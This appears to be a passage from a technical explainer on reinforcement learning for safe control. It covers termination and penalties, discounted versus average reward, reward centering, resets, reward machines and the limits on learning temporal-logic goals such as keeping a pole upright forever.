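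In theory a penalty above the threshold can be as large as the designer likes. In practice a huge one can discourage exploration or make the numerical problem harder to solve. The assumptions are also restrictive:

- **Time to failure.** Smooth equations of motion often allow a doomed system to hover for an arbitrarily long time, although the paper argues that real systems don't behave this way.
- **Chance.** If random disturbances can push the agent out of every safe state, no policy is completely safe, and the penalty goes back to being a price.
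- **Neural networks.** The proof requires the value of each state to be exact. A neural network estimates all values with shared parameters, so a large penalty outside the safe set can distort values inside it. Whether a finite penalty still works is an open question.

A penalty is also a poor way to permit a small amount of risk. In the paper's example, the rules allow a fatal but rewarding action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so nothing makes it take the action 10% of the time.

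Many current algorithms add a bonus for randomness, known as *entropy regularisation*. Every action, including fatal ones, then keeps some probability, so no finite penalty makes the agent perfectly safe. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proved that a large enough penalty brings the agent arbitrarily close to perfect safety. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state also matches the one in the problem with a strict safety rule. In the paper's cliff-edge grid, a larger randomness bonus moved the agent's most likely path away from the edge and made it longer.

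### Termination as a discount of zero

Textbooks often represent termination with an extra state that the agent can never leave and that always gives zero reward. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces this state with a discount factor that depends on the transition. If $\gamma_{t+1}$ is the discount on the transition from time $t$ to time $t+1$, the return is

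$$R_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}R_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2}R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

A discount of zero on one transition removes every later term from the return. To make pole balancing episodic, the designer sets the discount to 0 on the transition from the fall to the next upright start and to 0.99 everywhere else. The agent can then go straight to the next attempt, and the environment needs no extra state.

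Setting that one discount to 0.99 as well makes the task continuing. If the agent gets +1 on every step and a fall puts it straight back at the start, every policy has a discounted return of 100, so the agent has no reason to balance the pole. The continuing version therefore needs a separate penalty for falling.

The discount has to be set for each transition rather than for each state. In White's three-state chain, the agent starts in the first state and finishes by moving right from the third, which returns it to the first. If every arrival in the first state had a discount of zero, an agent that moved left from the second state would also appear to have finished. Setting the discount to zero only for the move from the third state to the first avoids this.

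The discount can also be between 0 and 1, and White calls a small positive one a *soft termination*. In White's example, a taxi has to collect a passenger and drop them off, with a penalty for each step and extra penalties for turning. With a discount of zero at the pick-up, the taxi ignored which way it would be facing afterwards and scored −8 in total. With a discount of 0.1, it approached from a better direction and scored −7.7. When White applied the zero discount to the state where the taxi is at the pick-up point with the passenger on board, the taxi kept leaving and coming back, because each return cut off the penalties for the journey ahead.

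### Why a time limit is different from a failure

A state in which the pole is still upright has a value of about 100, whether it occurs at the time limit or in the middle of an episode. If an algorithm treats the time limit as a fall, the last step gives that state a target of only 1. The algorithm then has conflicting targets for the same state and learns some average of them.

Pardo and colleagues propose different remedies depending on what the time limit means. If the task itself ends at the limit, the agent should see how much time is left. In one example, an agent can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives +1 for the jump and −1 for every step afterwards. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but the agent can't do this without knowing the time. When Hopper could see the time left in a 300-step episode, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end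 to gain distance.

That policy would soon fail if the robot had to keep going. Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper with a time limit that applied only during training, using the estimated value of the last state in place of the rewards after the cutoff. With episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The correction also fixed a problem that other researchers had attributed to *experience replay*, the practice of storing past steps and learning from them again. In a grid task, storing more steps had badly slowed learning, but with time limits handled properly, the number stored made almost no difference.

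Resets at arbitrary moments can help, provided the algorithm doesn't learn from them as outcomes. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) sent agents back to the start at random and skipped the value update for that jump. On a windy grid beside a cliff, moderate reset rates sped up learning without changing the final policy. Falling off the cliff also returned the agent to the start, but the agent learned from the large negative reward that came with the fall. Raising the discount factor, however, changed the best route from a long path far from the edge to a shorter, riskier one.

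### Ending episodes to enforce constraints

Since termination can deter failure, designers can also use it to enforce other limits. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) start from a task where the agent must maximise reward while keeping a total cost within a budget. They end the episode as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and give a final reward $r_e$. For deterministic tasks of fixed length, they prove that the best policy is the same as in the original task if $r_e$ is low enough.

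Ending the episode at the first violation lets any ordinary algorithm solve the task without spending time exploring what happens afterwards. If half of 1,000 states are forbidden, the paper's bound on reward lost during learning is about half as large in the worst case. But doing so also keeps the agent near its starting point, a problem Sun and colleagues call "limited state visitation". They address it with a recurrent network that summarises recent steps and helps the agent generalise to places it has seldom visited.

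The method succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy maze with lava and 8 of 10 on a hard one, while the best of three other algorithms succeeded in 4 and 2. In simulated walking and hopping tasks, neither the method nor a standard algorithm learned anything useful unless a fall ended the episode.

Strict termination works less well when there are dozens of limits. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, under more than 60 constraints on joint torque, foot impact, posture and so on. An untrained robot almost always violates at least one of them, so it would never get far enough to learn. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, makes termination a matter of degree. At each step the probability of termination is

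$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \,\min\!\left(1, \frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the worst recent violations, and $p_i$ is the highest termination probability that the constraint can cause. For hard constraints such as collisions, $p_i$ is 1. For soft ones, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The robot doesn't go back to the start after a violation. It keeps walking, and the algorithm multiplies all reward from that step on by $1-\delta$.

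If a joint exceeds its torque limit by half of the recent worst amount and $p_i$ is 0.25, $\delta$ is 0.125. For a robot that expects 100 in future reward, one such violation costs 12.5. If it violates the limit that much on every step, a stream of +1 rewards is worth only about 6.5 instead of 100. The robot therefore has a reason to recover at every moment, which strict termination doesn't provide. But a single violation still pays if it brings in more than about 14.3 of extra reward. (The threshold is above 12.5 because the algorithm scales down the extra reward too.)

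The simulated results on flat ground were as follows.

| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based method | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The first row applies the termination rule from Sun and colleagues inside CaT's own training set-up, so it is not a full test of their method. On a real obstacle course of stairs, a slope and a platform, the CaT robot succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When the researchers also made the commanded walking speed a constraint, success rose to 90.6%, but time over the torque limit rose to 1.7%.

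CaT, like ordinary termination, depends on the sign of the reward. Multiplying a negative reward by $1-\delta$ brings it closer to zero, so the robot benefits from the violation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) raises the same objection to setting the reward to zero whenever an agent breaks a rule. Chane-Sane and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that rewards are never negative. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses CaT to train a robot that sees through a camera, ensures this by adding 0.5 to the reward at every step and setting any result that is still negative to zero.

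Researchers disagree about whether only the worst violation should determine the penalty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that a robot that breaks several limits at once is penalised only for the worst one. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) treats the same feature as an advantage, because a designer can add constraints without retuning the others.

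*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer account of what such terminations optimise. It treats discounting as a random lifespan and each violation as an additional chance of dying. The agent maximises reward while keeping its probability of surviving that lifespan above a chosen level. Adding a constant $\kappa$ to every reward adds exactly $\kappa$ times the survival probability to the objective, which is the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. An alive bonus therefore sets the weight the objective gives to survival. In the paper's experiments, violations also add up, so breaking two limits is worse than breaking one.

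On a simulated human body with 90 muscles, the method matched the best gait of an earlier specialised method in 21 million steps instead of 90 million. However, it offers no hard guarantee about any single action, and it doesn't suit limits on a running total, such as fuel use. Milosevic and colleagues show that two policies can have the same survival score while one accumulates an arbitrarily larger total cost.

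### Failure is cheap in training

All these methods let the agent fail and try again. Sun's agent learned where the lava was by stepping into it. The flat-ground CaT policy trained for about an hour on 4,096 simulated robots, which is nearly 200 million steps by its published settings.

Agents can also learn to exploit being reset after a failure. Wan and colleagues trained simulated robots in an episodic version of a task, where nothing after a fall counted, and in a continuing version, where a fall incurred a penalty of 10 and the robot started again. They ran both policies in the continuing version for 10,000 steps. With SAC, a widely used algorithm, the humanoid trained on episodes fell 1.4 times on average and averaged a reward of 6.16 per step. The one trained on the continuing task ran more aggressively because the penalty for falling and restarting was small. It fell 163.5 times on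 average but earned a higher reward of 8.01 per step.

A higher penalty for falling often helped. Raising it from 1 to 100 cut the SAC humanoid's falls from 215.3 to 2.2, with almost no loss of reward when the penalties themselves are excluded. However, another simulated walker trained with SAC fell more often on average under the higher penalty, though its results varied widely between runs.

When a real robot breaks a leg or a chemical plant overheats, the owner has to repair it or do without it. Neither version models this. The episodic agent learns as if nothing happens after a failure, and the continuing agent learns as if the equipment works again on the next step. The cost of repairing or losing the equipment enters the agent's objective only if the designer includes it in the penalty.

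## Should an endless task be scored by discounted or by average reward?

The choice of score matters most when a failure is permanent. Suppose that running a machine hard earns 2 per step for 50 steps and then nothing, while running it gently earns 1 per step forever. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the return is $2(1-\gamma^{50})/(1-\gamma)$ for hard use and $1/(1-\gamma)$ for gentle use.

| Discount factor | Return from hard use | Return from gentle use |
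|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36.9 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 79 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 97.6 | 1,000 |

The two returns are equal when $\gamma^{50} = 1/2$, so the better choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.986. This threshold depends on how long the machine survives hard use. If it broke after 500 steps instead, the threshold would be about 0.9986, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would wreck the machine.

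Gentle use always scores higher under average reward, the long-run reward per step. Hard use earns 100 in total, so its average approaches 0 as the number of steps grows, while gentle use averages 1. The same would be true if the machine survived a million steps of hard use, or earned 1,000 per step before it broke.

### Average reward and differential values

The average reward of a policy $\pi$ is

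$$r(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_T]}{T}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value when the agent follows $\pi$. This number ranks policies, but it doesn't tell the agent which states are good to be in. For that, the agent needs the *differential value* of a state, the total amount by which future rewards exceed or fall short of the average:

$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\big(R_{t+k} - r(\pi)\big)\,\Big|\, S_t = s\right]$$

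*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, A to B to C and back to A. The agent gets 3 for moving from A to B and nothing otherwise, so the average reward is 1 per step. The differential values are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The running total of reward minus 1 per step never settles in this loop, so each value is the long-run average of that total. A is the best place to start because the reward comes on the first step, and B is the worst because the reward is three steps away.

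For a new machine, hard use gives an average reward of 0 and a differential value of 100, while gentle use gives an average reward of 1 and a differential value of 0. An agent that compared the policies by differential value would wrongly choose hard use, so it has to compare them by average reward first.

Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, present an algorithm that learns both quantities, called *differential Q-learning*. The agent keeps a table $Q$ with an estimate for every action in every state, and a single estimate $\bar R$ of the best achievable average reward. After taking action $A$ in state $S$, receiving reward $R$ and arriving in state $S'$, it computes an error

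$$\delta = \Big(R + \max_{a} Q(S',a)\Big) - \Big(\bar R + Q(S,A)\Big)$$

and uses it to correct both estimates. It adds $\alpha\delta$ to the table entry $Q(S,A)$ and $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\bar R$, where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\eta$ is a positive constant. Suppose the agent estimates the average at 0.5, has zeros in its table and receives a reward of 1. The error is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1 and $\eta = 1$, the table entry rises to 0.05 and the estimated average to 0.55.

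Ordinary Q-learning has no $\bar R$ and multiplies the maximum by $\gamma$. The mean of all rewards so far would be a simpler estimate of the average, but it would reflect the agent's exploration as well as its best policy, because a learning agent sometimes tries actions at random.

Wan, Naik and Sutton tested the algorithm on a queue for ten servers, in which customers have priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8. The agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front and receives a reward equal to the priority of each customer it serves. Over 80,000 steps, the average reward in a typical run rose from about 2.2 per step, the result of accepting everyone, to about 2.6. The optimum is close to 2.7. An older algorithm, RVI Q-learning, estimates the average reward from the values of chosen state-action pairs. It reached similar results only when the researchers chose well among the 88 pairs, and its learning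 speed depended strongly on that choice.

The convergence proof for differential Q-learning applies only when values are stored in a table, and it requires a step size that depends on how often the agent has visited each entry, which practitioners seldom use. *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (Blaser, Wang and Zhang, 2026) removes the step-size requirement for differential TD learning, a related method that estimates the values of a fixed policy.

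### The case against discounting

If an agent can store a separate action for every state, discounting defines a best policy, because some policy has the highest discounted return from every state. A neural network can represent only some policies, and usually not that one. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff et al., 2019) argues that discounting then no longer defines a best policy. One representable policy will have a higher return than another from some states and a lower return from others, and discounting doesn't specify which states matter more.

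A designer could rank policies by a weighted average of their discounted state values. Putting all the weight on the starting state works for episodes, but in an endless task the agent may never see that state again. It seems more sensible to weight each state by the long-run share of time the agent spends there. If the probabilities of being in each state match those shares at one step, they match at every later step, so the expected reward at each step is the average reward $r(\pi)$. The weighted return is therefore $r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, which puts policies in the same order as average reward for any fixed discount factor. In the three-state loop with a discount factor of 0.8, the discounted values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. Their mean is 5, which is the average reward of 1 divided by $1-0.8$.

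Not every discounted algorithm maximises average reward. Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value from the agent's current state. With a discount factor of 0.95, a new machine is worth 36.9 under hard use, so the agent runs it hard. But a machine under hard use is broken nearly all the time, and a broken machine is worth nothing. If each state's value is weighted by the time spent in that state, hard use scores 0 and gentle use scores 20.

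The discount factor thus changes which behaviour the algorithm aims for, and the critical value differs from task to task. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example where the choice switches at about 0.80. Discounting can also keep an agent from reaching a goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a row of six positions with the goal at one end. From the other end, the five steps to the goal carry penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and there are no further penalties after that. Staying put carries a penalty of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the agent should accept the total penalty of 15 and go to the goal. With a discount factor below about 0.916, staying put is better because most of the endless penalty is so far in the future that it counts for little.

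### A discount close to 1

Defenders of discounting can answer that these examples only rule out low discount factors. Zhang and Ross (2021) note in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$ approaches the average reward. For the machine at $\gamma = 0.999$, this scaled return is 0.10 for hard use and 1 for gentle use. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) study a threshold below 1, the *Blackwell discount factor*, above which every policy that is best under discounting also has the best average reward. For the choice between hard and gentle use, this threshold is about 0.986.

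Naik, Shariff and colleagues accept that the threshold exists but doubt that it helps, because it depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which an agent that is still learning doesn't know. An operator who has never seen the machine break can't tell whether a discount factor of 0.99 is high enough. The safe course is to set the factor very close to 1, but most algorithms become unstable there.

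That instability comes from losing a convenient property of discounting. When an algorithm recomputes every value from the values of the next states, discounting multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. At 0.9, seven rounds are enough to halve the error, but guaranteeing the same reduction takes 69 rounds at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. At 1, the error is not guaranteed to shrink at all. The corresponding update for average reward also lacks this guarantee, and its equation can have several solutions. A designer therefore wants a high discount factor to get the goal right but a low one to make learning easier.

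Reward centering eases this conflict. Naik, Wan and colleagues start from a formula that splits a discounted value into three parts:

$$v^{\gamma}_\pi(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v_\pi(s) + e^{\gamma}_\pi(s)$$

The first part is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The second is the differential value, and the third is an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the three-state loop with $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The agent has to learn these accurately enough to distinguish differences of 1 or 2 between numbers near 100. If it subtracts its estimate of the average reward from every reward, it has to learn only 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

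On a version of the server queue, Naik, Wan and colleagues compared Q-learning with and without this subtraction, over 50 runs for each setting. With a discount factor of 0.999, the learned values were around 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Ordinary Q-learning got worse as the discount factor approached 1, but the centered version did not, even at 1. Centered Q-learning also learned equally well when the researchers added a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward, which substantially changed how ordinary Q-learning behaved. Centering suits only continuing tasks, because shifting every reward by a constant can change the goal of an episodic task.

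The score and the learning method are separate choices. A researcher can train an agent with discounted values and judge it by average reward, as Wan and colleagues did in their 2025 study of continuing tasks. The objection by Naik, Shariff and colleagues applies to using discounting to define success, and is much weaker against using it to train an agent.

### What average reward leaves out

A finite stretch of lost reward does not change the long-run average. An operator who leaves the machine idle for a million steps and then runs it gently has an average reward of 1, the same as one who runs it gently from the start. Every policy that eventually breaks the machine has an average of 0, whether the machine lasts 50 steps or 50 million.

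Suppose an agent balancing a pole gets +1 for each upright step and 0 for a fall, and something sets the pole upright again after each fall. If the pole falls at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the long-run average reward is still 1, even though the falls never stop. An agent that keeps changing its policy could produce this pattern, though a fixed policy in a finite environment couldn't. A perfect average therefore doesn't establish G up (always upright), or even F G up (eventually upright for good). With discounting, each fall lowers the return, though only slightly if the fall is far away.

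One remedy is to break ties among the policies with the best average by choosing the one with the highest differential values. Starting the machine at once has a differential value of 0, and idling first has one of −1,000,000. Dewanto and Gallagher point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) that average-reward methods already provide what is needed to define a family of such finer criteria without a discount factor.

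Permanent failure causes a harder problem. The guarantee for differential Q-learning assumes a *communicating* environment, in which some policy can get from any state to any other. The convergence rate in *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) needs a slightly weaker condition, which also allows states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does. A machine that can break permanently but can also be kept working meets neither condition. Its best average reward is 1 while it works and 0 once it is broken, so no single $\bar R$ fits both. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) had to translate logical goals into average reward in a way that preserved the ability to get from any state to any other.

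Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give the first largely model-free algorithms that work without the assumption and don't convert the whole problem to a discounted one. Their basic method has three steps:

1. It divides the states into regions within which the agent can move about freely, and sets aside the states that belong to no region.
2. It learns the best average reward available inside each region.
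3. It decides for each region whether to stay or to leave, and by which exit.

For the machine, the regions are "working", with a best average of 1, and "broken", with 0, so the method stays in "working". The algorithm must know in advance which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. It may also need data from several runs, because an agent that has entered one region may never see the others. Yu and Heidt found that this basic version can perform poorly early on because it optimises only the average. They built a second version that also aims for high differential values, which it estimates using discounting. Their results also remove an obstacle to average-reward learning with options.

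Discounting avoids part of the problem, since a discounted return has a best policy whether or not every state is reachable. But an agent with a single machine and no prior knowledge has to break the machine to learn that hard use breaks it. Wan and colleagues observe that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy in an environment with inescapable bad states. Their example is Hopper, which cannot stand up after a fall, and they left it out of their tests without resets.

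### Experiments with simulated robots

Wan and colleagues also measured how much a high discount factor hurts in practice. They trained four common algorithms on 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots, with ten runs of three million steps for each combination of algorithm and task. They compared the final average rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, measured as the gain over a random policy. The gain was smaller at 0.999 in 53 of the 60 combinations, although some differences were not statistically significant. Three of the seven exceptions came from one swimming robot that none of the algorithms had mastered at 0.99.

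Among the tasks in which a robot is put back on its feet after a fall, the humanoid task showed the most consistent losses. The table gives the change in its gain relative to the same algorithm with a discount factor of 0.99. DDPG and TD3 are related algorithms that learn a policy and a value estimate together.

| Algorithm | 0.999, without centering | 0.999, with centering | 1.0, with centering |
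|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −75% | −3% | −3% |
| TD3 | −53% | −13% | −1% |
| SAC | −68% | −9% | −10% |
| PPO | −42% | −7% | −9% |

The last column is nearly a test of average reward, because a centered algorithm with a discount factor of 1 uses the same kind of error as differential Q-learning. Its performance was only slightly lower than with a discount factor of 0.99. Centering also helped when 100 was added to every reward in the humanoid task. Three of the four algorithms ended up worse than random without centering, while none lost more than 8% with it.

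Centering helped less on tasks without resets. When the discount factor rose to 0.999 on a four-legged robot, the centered algorithms still lost between 10% and 66% of their gain. Wan and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon makes a task harder when the algorithm can't solve it even at 0.99. On the small queue, by contrast, centering removed the harm altogether.

When each version used its best tested settings, centering still raised the reward collected during training, by an average of 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. Most of the SAC average comes from the swimming robot, which improved by 2,273%. Without it, the average is about 7%. Wan and colleagues tested no algorithm designed for average reward, but they mention earlier papers, including Zhang and Ross's, that reported better results from such algorithms than from their discounted counterparts.

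Farrahi and Mahmood converted SAC to continuing tasks in a similar way, treating the reset after a fall as an ordinary step to a new state and subtracting a running average from each reward. On Hopper, their version earned a higher average reward than standard SAC in most runs. But its total reward between resets was less than 1,000, about what the robot gets for standing still until the time limit. The agent had learned to dive forward, fall, and dive again after the reset, because diving is faster than hopping.

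That behaviour was correct given its reward, since a fall in the continuing task only made the robot miss one bonus and return to the start. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant bonus and added a penalty of 500 for each fall. A robot that falls every 50 steps then loses 10 per step on average. With this change, continuing SAC hopped as well as the standard version, and its results depended less on the discount factor.

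Further experiments removed the resets that returned robots to the start at fixed intervals. In one task, a two-jointed arm had to touch a target, which moved only after a successful touch. SAC learned the task when the arm was reset every 50 steps, but without resets most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, and the arm spent long periods motionless or pressed against the limit of a joint. Tests suggested that the value network was the cause, because it seemed to rate a few situations so highly that the agent kept repeating the same actions. Performance recovered when the signals inside that network were normalised, or when the agent was made to act more randomly whenever its average reward stopped improving.

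Neither normalisation nor added randomness worked on both tasks. Farrahi and Mahmood gave a real robot arm the maintenance task of keeping a falling ball above a line on a screen, with a reward of 1 above the line and −10 below it. Normalisation repeatedly triggered emergency stops, while added randomness succeeded, though in only one run. On a simulated pole task with no reset after a fall, unmodified SAC learned without timed resets, but SAC with added randomness failed.

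### What a reset supplies

Subtracting the average reward did not help the arm find its target, because the problem was which states it visited. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list what episodes give an agent besides a score. Resets let it practise the same situations from controlled starting points and can rescue it from bad states. The end of an episode can also signal when to consolidate what it has learned or switch behaviour. Without episodes, the agent learns from a single, drifting stream of experience in which neighbouring steps are similar and earlier situations may not return, so it can forget how to handle them.

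Meinert and colleagues also see a benefit in avoiding resets. A reset can refill a resource that the agent used up or undo damage that it caused, which breaks the link between an action and its later consequences. If the agent doesn't know about the reset, the world also looks inconsistent, because the resource reappears for no visible reason. They think the label "episodic" matters less than whether a boundary gives the system information, restores an earlier state or erases an action's consequences.

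Suppose that during training the machine is repaired instantly and without penalty after every breakdown. Hard use then earns an average of 2 per step, and average reward favours it. If each repair takes 50 steps, hard use earns 100 in every 100 steps and ties with gentle use. If repairs take longer, gentle use wins. An agent trained with instant, penalty-free repairs will therefore learn to run the machine hard, even with the right criterion and a perfect algorithm. After training, it will ruin a machine that nobody can repair.

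## Can an agent learn a goal that refers to all future time?

G up (always upright) is a statement about infinitely many steps, but an agent experiences only finitely many. Designers could avoid this mismatch by using discounted rewards, in which the distant future hardly counts. Many use temporal logic anyway, because a reward that produces the right behaviour in one environment can produce the wrong behaviour in another.

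*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a choice between two routes. An agent has to reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. The first route always passes through a bad state for one step before reaching the goal. On the second, the agent slips with probability $p$ into a bad state that it can never leave, and otherwise reaches the goal without entering a bad state. Only the second route can succeed, which it does with probability $1-p$, so the agent should take it for any $p$ below 1.

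Suppose the designer gives +1 at the goal and $-r$ for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. The penalty for being stuck forever is then $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ times the penalty for passing through once. If $p$ is 0.1, the second route has half the expected penalty of the first, and any $r$ above 0.16 makes the agent choose it. If $p$ is 0.3, the second route has 1.5 times the expected penalty of the first. Raising $r$ then puts the second route, which is the correct one, at a greater disadvantage, so no penalty makes the agent choose it.

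The formula ¬bad U goal (no bad state until the goal) specifies the task correctly for every $p$. The agent then aims to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Littman and colleagues compare a specification of behaviour to a program that takes the environment as input, outputs a policy, and should work on every input.

### From a formula to a reward

Most learning algorithms need a reward, so someone has to translate the formula into one. A *reward machine* does this by running alongside the environment and tracking progress with a few states of its own. At each step it checks which conditions are true, such as "bad" or "goal", moves to a new state accordingly and issues a reward for the move.

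Three machine states are enough for the two routes: "clean", "spoiled" and "done". The machine starts in "clean". A bad state moves it to "spoiled", where it stays and gives no reward. Reaching the goal while "clean" moves it to "done" and gives +1. The first route now earns nothing and the second earns something whenever $p$ is below 1, so the designer no longer has to choose a penalty. The agent observes both the machine's state and the environment's. Given both states, the reward doesn't depend on anything earlier, so an ordinary algorithm can learn from it.

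Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that the machine's memory is essential, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and then stays away forever has the same average reward as a car that never goes, because a single visit doesn't affect a long-run average. A machine that counts visits can reward the two cars differently by giving +1 per step while the count is exactly one. Le and colleagues also prove that suitable machines can translate every temporal-logic formula into average reward, so that any policy with the best average also has the best chance of satisfying the formula. If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine also has to remember every transition seen so far, which can make it exponentially large.

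For G up, a simple machine is enough. It gives +1 per step until the first fall and 0 per step afterward. A run's average reward is 1 if the pole never falls and 0 if it ever does, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of satisfying G up. A pole that keeps falling, but ever more rarely, therefore no longer averages 1.

Automatic translation often produces machines too large for a person to interpret. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) keeps the machine small by writing the events that change its state in *signal temporal logic*, whose formulas refer to measured quantities and time intervals. Such a formula has a margin as well as a truth value. If the pole has to stay within 12 degrees for one second and its worst tilt is 9 degrees, the margin is 3 degrees. The method was tested on cart-pole and other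 tasks. It works best with events that cover a short time, because the margin of a formula about a whole episode is not very informative until the episode is over.

### Two environments that mirror each other

Average reward can therefore express G up, but an agent may still be unable to learn it. Yang and colleagues studied this using a standard called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designer picks a tolerance $\epsilon$ and an error rate $\delta$. The algorithm gets a number of interactions that depends only on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must then return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the environment's transition probabilities are.

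Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted return. For temporal logic, Yang and colleagues proved that they exist if and only if the formula is *finitary*, which means that for some fixed number $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether it is true. "Up for the first 500 steps" is finitary, but G up, F up (eventually up) and F G up (eventually up for good) are not. "Stay charged until home" is not finitary either, because although some finite records confirm or refute it, a robot can stay charged and away from home for longer than any fixed $H$.

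The proof uses two environments that are mirror images. In both, the agent starts in state *g* and has two actions:

| Action in *g* | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | to *h* with probability $p$, otherwise stays | to *q* with probability $p$, otherwise stays |
| $a_2$ | to *q* with probability $p$, otherwise stays | to *h* with probability $p$, otherwise stays |

Once the agent enters *h* or *q*, it stays there forever. Suppose its goal is to eventually reach *h*, written F *h*. The right action is $a_1$ in Environment 1 and $a_2$ in Environment 2. An agent that keeps taking the right action reaches *h* with probability 1, however small $p$ is, and one that keeps taking the wrong action ends up in *q* with probability 1.

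Until the agent sees a transition out of *g*, its experience is the same in both environments, so it can only guess which one it is in. For any policy, including one that mixes the two actions, the probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both.

The probability that $N$ tries all leave the agent in *g* is $(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.001$, 1,000 tries miss the informative transition 37% of the time. An agent that has to guess in those cases will be wrong at least half the time in one of the environments. To keep its error rate down to $\delta$ in both, it needs

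$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

An error rate of 5% requires at least 2,302 tries if $p$ is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. The agent doesn't know $p$, and any number of tries fixed in advance will be almost useless if $p$ is small enough.

The same argument covers G ¬*q* (never reach *q*). Both actions eventually take the agent out of *g*, so with probability one, a run avoids *q* exactly when it reaches *h*. This means an agent that can't learn to reach *h* can't learn to avoid *q* either.

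Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a run that repeats one pattern forever, where a departure from the pattern, however late, would change whether the run satisfies the formula. For G up, the pattern is an upright pole and the departure is a permanent fall. If *g* and *h* count as "up" and *q* as "down", learning G up in the two environments is the same problem as learning to reach *h*.

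The theorem holds even if the agent can reset to the start at will, or use a simulator to sample any action in any state. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on the mirror-image environments, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller $p$ was, the more samples the algorithms needed to succeed 90% of the time, so a user who doesn't know $p$ can't tell whether an algorithm has had enough samples.

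The theorem is about guarantees that cover every environment, so an agent may still learn G up in a particular one. But the theorem limits what we can conclude from a good record. A thousand perfect episodes of 500 steps total half a million steps. A controller that drops the pole on average once in a million steps has a 61% chance of producing that record, but its probability of satisfying G up is zero.

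### Why discounted return escapes the theorem

With discounting, an agent loses little return by misjudging a rare event. Suppose it gets +1 for every step outside *q*, the discount factor is 0.99, and $p$ is one in a million. Always taking the wrong action lowers its return by about 0.01%, but lowers its probability of satisfying G ¬*q* from 1 to 0.

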